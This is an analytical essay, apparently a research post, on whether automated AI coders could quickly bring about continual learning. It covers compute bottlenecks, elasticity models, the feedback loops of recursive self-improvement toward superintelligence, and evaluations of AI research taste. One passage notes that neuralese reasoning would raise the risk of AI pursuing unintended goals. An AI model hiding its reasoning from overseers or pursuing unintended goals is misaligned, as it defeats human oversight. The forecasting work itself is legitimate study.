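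Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this training to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down experts' knowledge as rules. Experts now supply worked examples instead. In June 2026 Patel wrote that each skill takes at least hundreds of these examples, and that a model may attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

The obvious reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy relearn it for every user. If teaching a model to use spreadsheets costs $50 million and ten million people use the result, the training costs $5 per user. Even a model that could learn spreadsheets on the job would waste time and computing power by doing so ten million times. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. In June 2026 he went further, writing that companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training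 and still make money, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions.

A company that expected human-level continual learning next year would therefore still have good reason to teach common skills this year, so the spending is weak evidence of what the companies expect. This reply does not cover the biologist's case, though. No company will spend $50 million to teach a model how one lab prepares its slides, and learning on the job is the only affordable way to acquire thousands of skills like that. So Patel's point about jobs still holds, but his inference from the spending would be stronger if companies were paying heavily to teach skills that only one customer needed.

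The companies also want revenue now. Patel had cited a report that OpenAI was using Wall Street staff to produce training data. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought OpenAI was probably doing this to sell specialised models to high-paying customers in the short term, so the practice would not be evidence of its longer-term plan.

Another reader suggested that the training might itself lead to continual learning, because a model that has practised in enough different environments might learn how to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training. Patel has since moved part of the way towards this view. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from June 2026, he describes practice on checkable tasks as preparation for learning on the job, because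 it produces an agent competent enough to start gaining real-world experience. Six months earlier, he had said the same practice would be pointless if learning on the job was near.

### Whether substitutes could be good enough

Kokotajlo suggested substituting note files, frequent weight updates and a fleet of agents that builds its own training tasks for human-like learning. Other optimists would add very long contexts. Employers often say new staff take six months to become productive, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context.

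Keeping months of work in a model's context would take a lot of memory. Someone who reads and thinks through 40,000 tokens each working day processes about 5 million in six months. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the longest inputs available in January 2026 were around 1 to 2 million tokens. A model also stores a set of numbers for every token it has read. Patel estimates that Meta's Llama 3 70B, an older model, needs 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 5 million tokens would need 1.6 terabytes, about eleven times the size of the model, for every worker it replaced. Researchers already have ways to compress this memory, and Patel doubts that the design of the network is the main obstacle. He still thinks the lessons eventually have to get back into the weights, because a store that grows with every user's experience would become unmanageable, and because people learn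 by extracting a few useful insights, not by keeping a full record.

Another problem, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told Patel, is that models may get worse when a company trains them on short inputs and then runs them on long ones. Patel took this as a hint that skills practised on short tasks do not fully carry over to long ones. Greenblatt is more hopeful about in-context learning. He finds it very plausible that building on it, perhaps with neuralese, will lead to better continual learning, but he warns that neuralese would greatly increase the risk of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

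Note files take up much less space, but the model has to find the right note when it needs it. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that Claude's memory system routinely brings up irrelevant facts, for example by connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

A model whose weights are updated frequently doesn't have to look up what it has learned, but the updates need a lot of data. The coding tool Cursor keeps updating its autocomplete model from more than 400 million requests a day, and the model learns the same thing from all of them, namely which suggested edits users accept. A single user's session may give a person plenty to learn from but still have far too little data for this kind of training. Pooling experience from many copies of a model would help with lessons that many jobs share, but not with the habits of one office.

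A fleet could build practice tasks to make up for the missing data if the work is what Patel calls "grindable", meaning many copies can attempt the same task from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to their own copy of a program. They cannot all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. They also cannot rerun an election or a court case to find out which decision determined the outcome.

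These objections are weaker for AI research than for most other jobs. Much of the work consists of code and text, so notes can capture more of it. Agents can repeat small experiments from the same starting point and compare the scores. Forethought adds that an AI company has full access to the place where its research happens, so it can study each failure and build training for it. The fast forecast only requires substitutes that work inside an AI company. They could fall short in Patel's video editor example and still speed up the search for something better. They would help least with research directions that take months to show whether they work, because a company gets few chances to learn from those.

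The AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further than Kokotajlo. According to Transformer, he thinks companies only need to keep scaling up their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". If he is right, the problem Patel describes will disappear without any breakthrough in learning.

### A first version soon, human level later

Patel does not expect anyone to solve continual learning all at once. He compares it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and which companies are still improving. In December 2025, he predicted that a company would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026. He thought this would count as real progress, but that human-level continual learning was perhaps 5 to 10 years away. He expected significant progress by 2030, but thought that AI would still not have automated all knowledge work and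 that he would have noticed other abilities it lacked.

Patel's essay on learning on the job describes what the end of 2027 might look like. An AI works alongside a user for a week, and the user gives the result a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the week went well, the company trains the lessons into the base model. One method is on-policy self-distillation. A copy of the model without the week's context attempts the work, and training moves its predictions towards those of a copy that has the context. This method needs no separate checker, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. Another method, which Patel considers much more speculative, is "dreaming", in which the model builds simulations of what it has seen at work and practises in them. He thinks that by then AI could be improving mainly through experience gained in use.

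His view had changed considerably since June 2025, when he saw "no obvious way" to fit continuous learning into current models. A year later he listed several ideas he thought ought to work. He did not give a new date for human-level learning, and weekly updates after a thumbs up would still fall well short of the way a person learns from a remark. But the more the problem consists of testing and combining known ideas, the more an automated coder could help.

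Patel's view that continual learning will come gradually also weakens his claim that AI without it cannot help discover it. If partial continual learning arrives before or alongside coding automation, automated researchers will already have some of it. An AI that retained useful lessons from week to week would be better at long research projects, including improving its own learning. Patel's two views fit together best if the early versions are too limited to help with research.

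The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a longer estimate on Patel's podcast in October 2025. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* covers the interview, which included a section titled "AGI Is Still a Decade Away". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do the work of a human employee, and Karpathy listed continual learning among the things current agents lacked. Ten years from the interview is late 2035, the far end of Patel's range, though continual learning could arrive before the other missing abilities. Transformer also quotes Karpathy as expecting a major change in how language models work and putting continual learning "three or four or five" big papers away. He gave no dates for those papers, so this does not change his ten-year estimate, but faster research could plausibly produce them sooner.

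## The bottleneck case: experiments need computing power as well as programmers

Each of the big papers that Karpathy thinks are still needed for continual learning would require experiments, and experiments need chips as well as code. Automating the coding doesn't give a company more chips. Some researchers therefore expect that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only to a limited extent, however well the automated coders learn.

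Tom Davidson thinks AI could set off runaway software progress, and he calls the need for computing power the best objection to that view. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptics' case, which is that researchers can't work out by thought alone which changes to a model will help, so they have to run experiments. Careful planning saves some compute, but past a certain point more planners make no difference. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more experiments to find, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow down.

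Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, made the same argument in economists' terms in a post that Davidson quotes. If insight and experiments complement each other, Epoch wrote, a software-driven acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Epoch knew of no good estimate of how strongly they complement each other in AI research, so it used an estimate for labour and machinery in US factories. Using that figure, it expected the acceleration to end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

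### How the ceiling arises

The argument rests on a standard formula for combining two inputs:

research speed = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ).

L is research labour and E is experiment compute, both measured as multiples of the company's starting amounts, so research speed is 1 when L = E = 1. The weight a is how much labour matters at the start. If a is 0.5, 1% more labour makes research about 0.5% faster. The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if σ is below 1, it can't.

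If E stays at 1 and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and a hundredfold increase in labour L shrinks the term L^ρ to 1/100 of its previous value. As labour grows without limit, the term approaches zero and speed approaches a maximum of (1 − a)^(1/ρ), which is 2 when a = 0.5.

| σ | ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, but a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
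| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | No limit |

Every column except the last uses a = 0.5. In the opening case, research must run eight times as fast on average. With a = 0.5 and the original chips, no amount of labour would achieve that if σ is 0.67 or below. If σ is 0.8, it would take about 780 times the original labour for the whole year.

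Eli Lifland said on AXRP that, as far as he could recall, unlimited coding would speed up research by a factor of roughly 15 in his model. That is close to the 0.8 row, though the comparison is loose because L in the formula includes all the thinking that goes into research and his figure is for coding alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland's starting uplift of 5 also fits that row. They supposed that coding would go about 100 times as fast, and the formula turns a hundredfold increase in labour into a speed of 5.3. So the fast forecast already assumes that scarce compute keeps most of the extra coding from speeding up research, and its critics have to claim that compute limits the speedup even more.

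The ceiling also depends heavily on a, which gets less attention than σ. In a competitive market, a should equal labour's share of research spending. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute takes about two thirds of that spending at a leading company, which would put a at one third. For σ = 0.8, the ceiling is then about 5, compared with 16 when a is 0.5, the value Davidson uses. He chose 0.5 because companies pay very high salaries and researchers also keep asking for more chips, so neither input can be nearly worthless at the margin. This shows that a is not close to 0 or 1, but it gives no reason to prefer a half to a third. A commenter on his post suspects that companies spend too little on labour for historical reasons, in which case the spending share would understate a.

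Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights gives ceilings from 2 to 100. He doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, because they come from industries where inputs changed modestly, whereas automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. His own range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, and −0.2 gives a ceiling of about 30. If that range is right, compute would do little to slow the early part of a takeoff.

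### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute that gets the research done. If so, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by σ%.

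Measuring compute as a number of operations gave an estimated σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes, with no ceiling on what extra labour alone could achieve. The estimate fell to −0.10 when compute was measured as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute it used to train its main models. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a hundredfold increase in coding labour would add nothing unless the company could also run more of these experiments.

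A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, while the company's main training run and its research compute per employee both grow a hundredfold. If we measure raw compute, the ratio of compute to labour has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in relative price, so σ = log 100 / log 10 = 2. But a near-frontier experiment now needs a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, despite the change in relative price, so if we measure experiments, σ = 0.

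The real data roughly fit this pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the main models. If they do, the second version is closer to the truth. Otherwise, raw compute is the right measure.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. A lack of direct figures for research compute seriously weakens the second version. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They were therefore assuming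 the number of near-frontier experiments rather than measuring it, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be "badly wrong".

A later Epoch estimate puts about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute outside the final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures may define research differently. Replacing one constant ratio with another would leave both values of σ unchanged, but a ratio that had shifted over the decade would change them. The raw-compute result is also fragile, since σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just under the line between substitutes and complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way. With equal weights, even a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling above 300, far more than the fast forecast needs for continual learning.

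Three papers from 2026 do not settle whether compute is a bottleneck. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings "inconclusive". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds "mixed evidence". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiment compute could hold back progress but leaves this out of its model.

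Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper option: asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers estimated a 10% speedup from doubling researchers and 60% from doubling compute, for example, the case for a compute bottleneck would be much stronger than if they estimated 40% for each.

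### Getting more out of scarce chips

One commenter on Davidson's post calls it implausible that faster and better thinking would speed up research only a little without more chips. The commenter argues that a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff thought ten times more slowly and were no better than OpenAI's median technical employee, would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. It would then be a strange coincidence if the benefit of faster and better thinking stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson considers this probably the strongest argument against the bottleneck view.

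The argument is weaker than it looks, because in the formula, cutting labour slows research more than adding labour by the same factor speeds it up. With equal weights and a σ of 0.67, the slow company, with a tenth of the labour, would do research 4.3 times slower because some of its chips would stand idle. The fast company, with ten times the labour, would be only 2.3 times faster because its researchers would have to wait for chips. Someone can therefore expect the slow company to do badly and still believe in a ceiling of 4.

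The same commenter makes a better argument from history. Compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would by now limit progress so tightly that companies would hardly want more chips. Davidson finds this compelling against the raw-compute version of the ceiling. The argument is weaker if the limit is near-frontier experiments, because the number of those a company can run has changed far less.

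Researchers can also learn more from each experiment, which Whitfill and Wu allow for with a multiplier. If results from runs a thousandth of frontier size carry over to the full size, a company can run a thousand informative experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. If AI could extrapolate reliably from runs a tenth as large as those, the company could run ten times as many experiments, and the ceiling would rise tenfold. But judging which small results to trust is part of research taste, which an automated coder doesn't need to have.

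An automated coder can still save compute by catching bugs before a run starts and rewriting code so that the chips spend less time idle. These savings are limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if low-level code already gets 50% of what the chip could deliver, a rewrite can at most double its speed.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could support a growing number of experiments. Whether this helps depends again on what counts as an experiment. A training method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles the number of fixed-size tests a company can run. If the company also uses the method to train a better main model on the same chips, the experiments have to scale up with that model, and Whitfill and Wu note that the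 gain then cancels out.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

The ceilings above assume that E stays fixed, but companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year. If a company had unlimited labour and its experiment compute grew that fast, a ceiling of 4 would rise to 13 after a year. The ceiling would average 7.7 over the year, almost enough to finish the work that would take humans alone eight years in the opening case.

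That calculation is valid only if the eight years assume fixed hardware. Applying the growth to Patel's 5 to 10 calendar years would count it twice.

Bigger training runs also use up part of the new supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If both trends continued at a typical company, the number of near-frontier experiments it could run would fall by about a sixth to a third each year. Davidson takes the long-run mismatch between the two growth rates as evidence against the bottleneck, because progress in algorithms has not visibly slowed. A commenter replies that each leading company may have kept up its own experiments by raising its budget. A company could also postpone its next large training run during a takeoff and use the chips for research.

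Automated coders need chips, as experiments do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That share must have started below 1% and may still be small, but it can't keep growing at that rate for long. The automated coder milestone allows the AI 5% of a company's compute, which would barely reduce the compute available for other uses. Running many more agents than 5% can support would take chips away from the experiments they were meant to speed up.

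The supply of computing power could also grow more slowly than the trend. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations matter more for a takeoff in the 2030s than for one in the next year or two, when most new capacity would come from sites already under construction.

### Whether good ideas show up in small experiments

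If researchers could find every important advance with small models, an AI company would already have enough chips for an enormous number of tests. To examine how far past advances depended on scale, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reversed well-known improvements to a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer behind today's language models, had reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

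They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets suggests that switching to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

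Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the most valuable ideas may bring only modest gains in small tests, and that some might even make small models worse. A shortage of chips would then make advances harder to discover as well as harder to use. But the study's largest model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figures for 2023 come from extending a line across several orders of magnitude. The transformer's advantage was also already large in these tiny models and grew visibly from one size to the next, so researchers with few chips could have spotted it by testing several small sizes and comparing the slopes.

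Other advances are easier to miss in small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post for Epoch, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models were much larger. Josephson's team tested several advances on a model of 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size together cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.5, whereas he credits advances that need large scale with cutting it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Even so, he thinks leading companies can find most of these large-scale advances with mid-sized runs on dozens or hundreds of chips, without repeated runs at full size.

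Past advances may also have favoured large models because those were what companies were building. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university groups already do. Lifland's adjustment for a shift towards research that needs less compute relies on the same idea. DeepSeek is a partial precedent. Josephson reports that export controls limited its access to chips, and that it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1. However, the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, so the chip shortage changed how the company used compute more than it removed the need for it.

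### Testing continual learning on small models

None of these experiments tested a method for continual learning, which concerns what happens after a model's main training. They measured how much compute a model needs to learn to predict text during that training. Josephson therefore left out techniques applied afterwards. He expects research on those techniques to have quite different compute needs, because it often uses smaller models but many more experiments. Automated coders would also help most with research that runs many experiments, each needing little compute.

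Parts of the problem appear at small scale. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting on simple sums in 1989, and researchers can test remedies on networks that take very little computing power to train. Methods such as on-policy self-distillation adjust an existing model, so a company can try them on a capable model without training one from scratch. A new network design, such as one with recurrent internal memory, would take more computing power to test, because each version needs its own main training run.

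Patel's threshold is harder to test with small models, because they can't edit videos well enough for researchers to tell whether six months of experience improves them. In-context learning is a discouraging precedent, since it first became impressive in GPT-3, a very large model for 2020. Some difficulties may appear only when a model has many users, as the value of multi-query attention did. A method that stores separate lessons for each person could work in the laboratory but need too much memory for a hundred million customers.

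How much automated coders can help depends heavily on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If a company uses nine tenths of its research and development compute for experiments and one tenth for final training runs, it could run 9,000 experiments that each use a thousandth of the final runs' total compute, or 90 that each use a tenth. The real numbers would be lower, because no company would devote all its experiments to continual learning. Automated coders could be very useful for preparing and analysing 9,000 experiments. But 90 a year is fewer than two a week, and human engineers could write the code for those themselves, so faster coding would bring continual learning hardly any closer.

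A realistic project would probably need both small and near-full-scale experiments. Suppose that humans working without AI would need eight more years, six for work on small models and two for work near full scale. If AI speeds up the small-scale work tenfold and the rest twofold, the first part would take about seven months and the second a year, for a total of 1.6 years. Even if AI sped up the small-scale work further, the total could not fall below one year.

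Cunningham and colleagues think that AI agents could become good at improving benchmark scores but remain much worse at making breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new environments. They also suggest that an AI might, while pursuing better scores, find an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights during use. For that to happen on a limited supply of chips, researchers would first need a test that takes little computing power and in which a small model's score predicts how well a large one will learn on the job.

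## Whether the speed-up would grow or fade

Scarce chips limit how much automated coding would speed up research at first. If research began at five times the human-only pace, it would have to keep accelerating after AI had replaced the human coders to fit ten human-only years into one. In AI 2027, this acceleration comes from a feedback loop. Lifland explained on AXRP that more capable AI does faster research, which makes AI more capable still.

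The speed-up could fade because researchers find the easier ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. Cunningham and colleagues write that steady progress has required increasing research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI could therefore contribute to its own improvement and still improve more and more slowly, if the problems get harder faster than it gets better at solving them.

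### Better taste against harder problems

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* gives an informal test of which force is stronger. The test starts with an automated researcher as good as the top human experts and compares how long it takes for research to double its taste once and then a second time. If the second doubling is faster, better taste alone is making progress accelerate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a taste-only singularity, and in its model, whether one happens depends on two numbers, m and β. It focuses on taste because extra coding helps less and less once a shortage of chips holds up experiments.

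Let S be software efficiency and R be research effort, which is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the company gets through experiments. With both measured as multiples of their starting values, the pace of progress relative to the starting pace is

growth rate of S = R / S^β.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once software is ten times as efficient, it takes 10^β times the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. In the long run, accumulated research effort must grow by a factor of 10^β for each tenfold gain in efficiency.

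Better software also gives the AI better taste. The model assumes that each tenfold gain in efficiency brings m tenfold gains in taste. If chips and coding labour stay fixed, research effort rises only through taste, so R = S^m and

growth rate of S = S^(m − β).

If m is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If m is smaller, the growth rate falls.

The median values in December 2025 were m = 0.248 and β = 0.315. At these values, a tenfold gain in efficiency would make taste 10^0.248 ≈ 1.8 times as good, but keeping up the pace would take 10^0.315 ≈ 2.1 times the effort. Progress would therefore slow to about 86% of its earlier rate. To hold the rate steady, taste would have to improve 27% faster for the same gain in software.

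The estimate of m depends partly on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills and on how much the best researchers differ from ordinary ones. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. It extends the same curve beyond the human range, so an AI three times as far above the median as that researcher would get about 50 times as much as the median. A commenter who wrote a summary of the model had "no idea" whether this was right. One of the modellers cited a survey that supported the shape of the curve, but it had only 12 respondents and covered only the human range.

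### What the condition means in months

The AI Futures Project expresses the same contest in calendar terms with a ratio called b, the time one doubling of research uplift takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, the doublings get faster. On taste alone,

b = 2^(β/m − 1).

This follows from the growth rate above. Uplift doubles when S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m), which changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1 − β/m). The next doubling is shorter if that second factor is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

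In AI 2027, the median ratio of each doubling time to the one before was about 0.7, so each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The December model's median estimates give a ratio of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Most of the change between the two models comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

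Suppose that uplift starts at 5 and first doubles after six months.

| b | Three doublings of uplift | Ten human-only years of research | A hundred human-only years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 months | 11.0 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 18 months | 11.5 months | 29 months |
| 1.2 | 22 months | 11.7 months | 34 months |

The choice of b makes a large difference to the last column, which is roughly the distance to superintelligence in the April 2025 forecast, but it changes the time for ten human-only years of research by less than a month. Most of those ten years of research are finished before the second doubling ends, so b has little time to affect the total. For continual learning, the starting uplift and the length of the first doubling matter far more than whether later doublings speed up or slow down.

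The first doubling could easily take longer than six months, because the ratio b describes progress after AI has automated all of AI research, and an automated coder may still have worse taste than most of the staff. In the model, AI first replaces the researchers with the worst taste, which raises the company's average taste only slowly. The gains speed up later, when everyone relies on the AI's judgment.

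A ratio above 1 also does not mean that takeoff stalls, because companies keep adding chips and coding automation still contributes something. Takeoff in the full model is therefore faster than b alone implies. With Lifland's inputs, the middle simulation still went from AC to superintelligence in five years. A ratio below 1 cannot last forever, since at 0.7, for example, uplift would become infinite after 20 months. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026) expect frictions to flatten such curves into an S shape, and say that nobody knows where the flattening would begin for AI research.

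### What recent progress implies

Cunningham and colleagues study a broader loop that includes everything AI contributes to research, both taste and coding. They describe it with elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements directly, by making the next ones harder or easier to find, and indirectly, by making AI more capable and therefore more useful to researchers. If the elasticities of these two effects add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even when the company adds no staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. The direct elasticity is 1 − β, so the sum is greater than 1 when the indirect elasticity is greater than β. The condition m > β is the special case in which AI helps only through taste.

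To put numbers on this, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They then rearrange the condition so that the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that go into improving it. The ratio of the two growth rates, ln 3 / ln 3, is 1.
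- **The gain in capability from better software.** Across past models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) added roughly 6.5 points to the score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the same gain in software efficiency adds as much.
- **The gain in research effort from each extra point.** This is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be more than 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15%.

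For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

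Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate falls from 9% to about 4%. The fourfold figure also describes only the staff's own work, and labour is only one part of research effort. But the 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If research productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the return on those points would have been 17%, enough to meet the condition, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

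The threshold is just as uncertain as the 9% estimate. A newer estimate, which also counts improvements outside the main training run, has software efficiency improving tenfold a year. This would raise the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. The threshold would rise again if research inputs were also growing faster than threefold a year, as the rapid spread of coding agents suggests. The calculation shows which quantities to measure, but its inputs are too rough to show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

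More direct evidence comes from a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns declined much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but they fit the idea that AI quickly runs out of improvements that are easy for it to find.

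Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training has two steps, each using half of the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total compute falls by only about half, and further work on that step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect the largest boosts in work where checking whether a change helped takes few resources, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and smaller boosts in designing new architectures.

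### Tests of AI's research taste

P-Zero Research has since published the evaluation behind the preliminary result for Claude Opus 5. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. The model gets 40 hours of use on one H100 chip and up to 120 hours of clock time for each of eight research problems, which include choosing training data and training small language models.

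For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt on each problem. The experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as a saving in compute. If an expert needs 20 hours on the chip to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has twice the expert's taste.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, scored 2.3 on this measure (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among leading models, taste doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

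These trends imply very different values of m. In the AI Futures Project's model, taste depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If taste doubles every 3 months, it grows sixteenfold a year, so m would be log₁₀ 16 ≈ 1.2, nearly four times the December value of β. If taste doubles every 14 months, m would be about 0.26, very close to the median the AI Futures Project had chosen. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into a later version of the model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it extends a trend that has lasted less than a year.

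Measured against the expert's result, the models' final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout, without the same acceleration. Both trends can be right, because experts may improve very little in their last 20 hours. A model that is only slightly better could then reach the expert's final score in half the time. The compute saving is the more relevant measure for a company short of chips, but how far the research eventually gets may matter more for a problem that nobody has solved.

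All eight problems also have a clear score and quick feedback. The test supplies the problems, so it does not measure how well models choose what to work on. Models look weaker where scoring is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. This test measures only agreement, and the researchers could be wrong about which proposal would have worked.

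In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which experiments were most worth running. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the first experiment each model had written down. The models therefore proposed many worthwhile experiments, but there was little evidence that they knew which to try first.

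### Whether continual learning would share in the acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In their model, only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. A company's AI could therefore keep getting better at improving training code while its ability to do other jobs improved no faster than before, perhaps because those jobs lacked good training data. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mainly in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics.

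Continual learning at Patel's threshold is broad, since it covers any white-collar job, and slow to score. If a trial lasts six months, a company can run many at once but can learn from the results and try again only about twice a year.

Parts of the problem are much easier to score. A program can check whether a model retains what it learned last week, whether it has lost older skills, and how many corrections it needs before it stops making the same mistake in unfamiliar code. AI that is good at raising scores could make rapid progress on these tests, and some of that progress should carry over to real jobs. But the models could get better at the tests without getting much better at learning a job, and it could be months before anyone found out.

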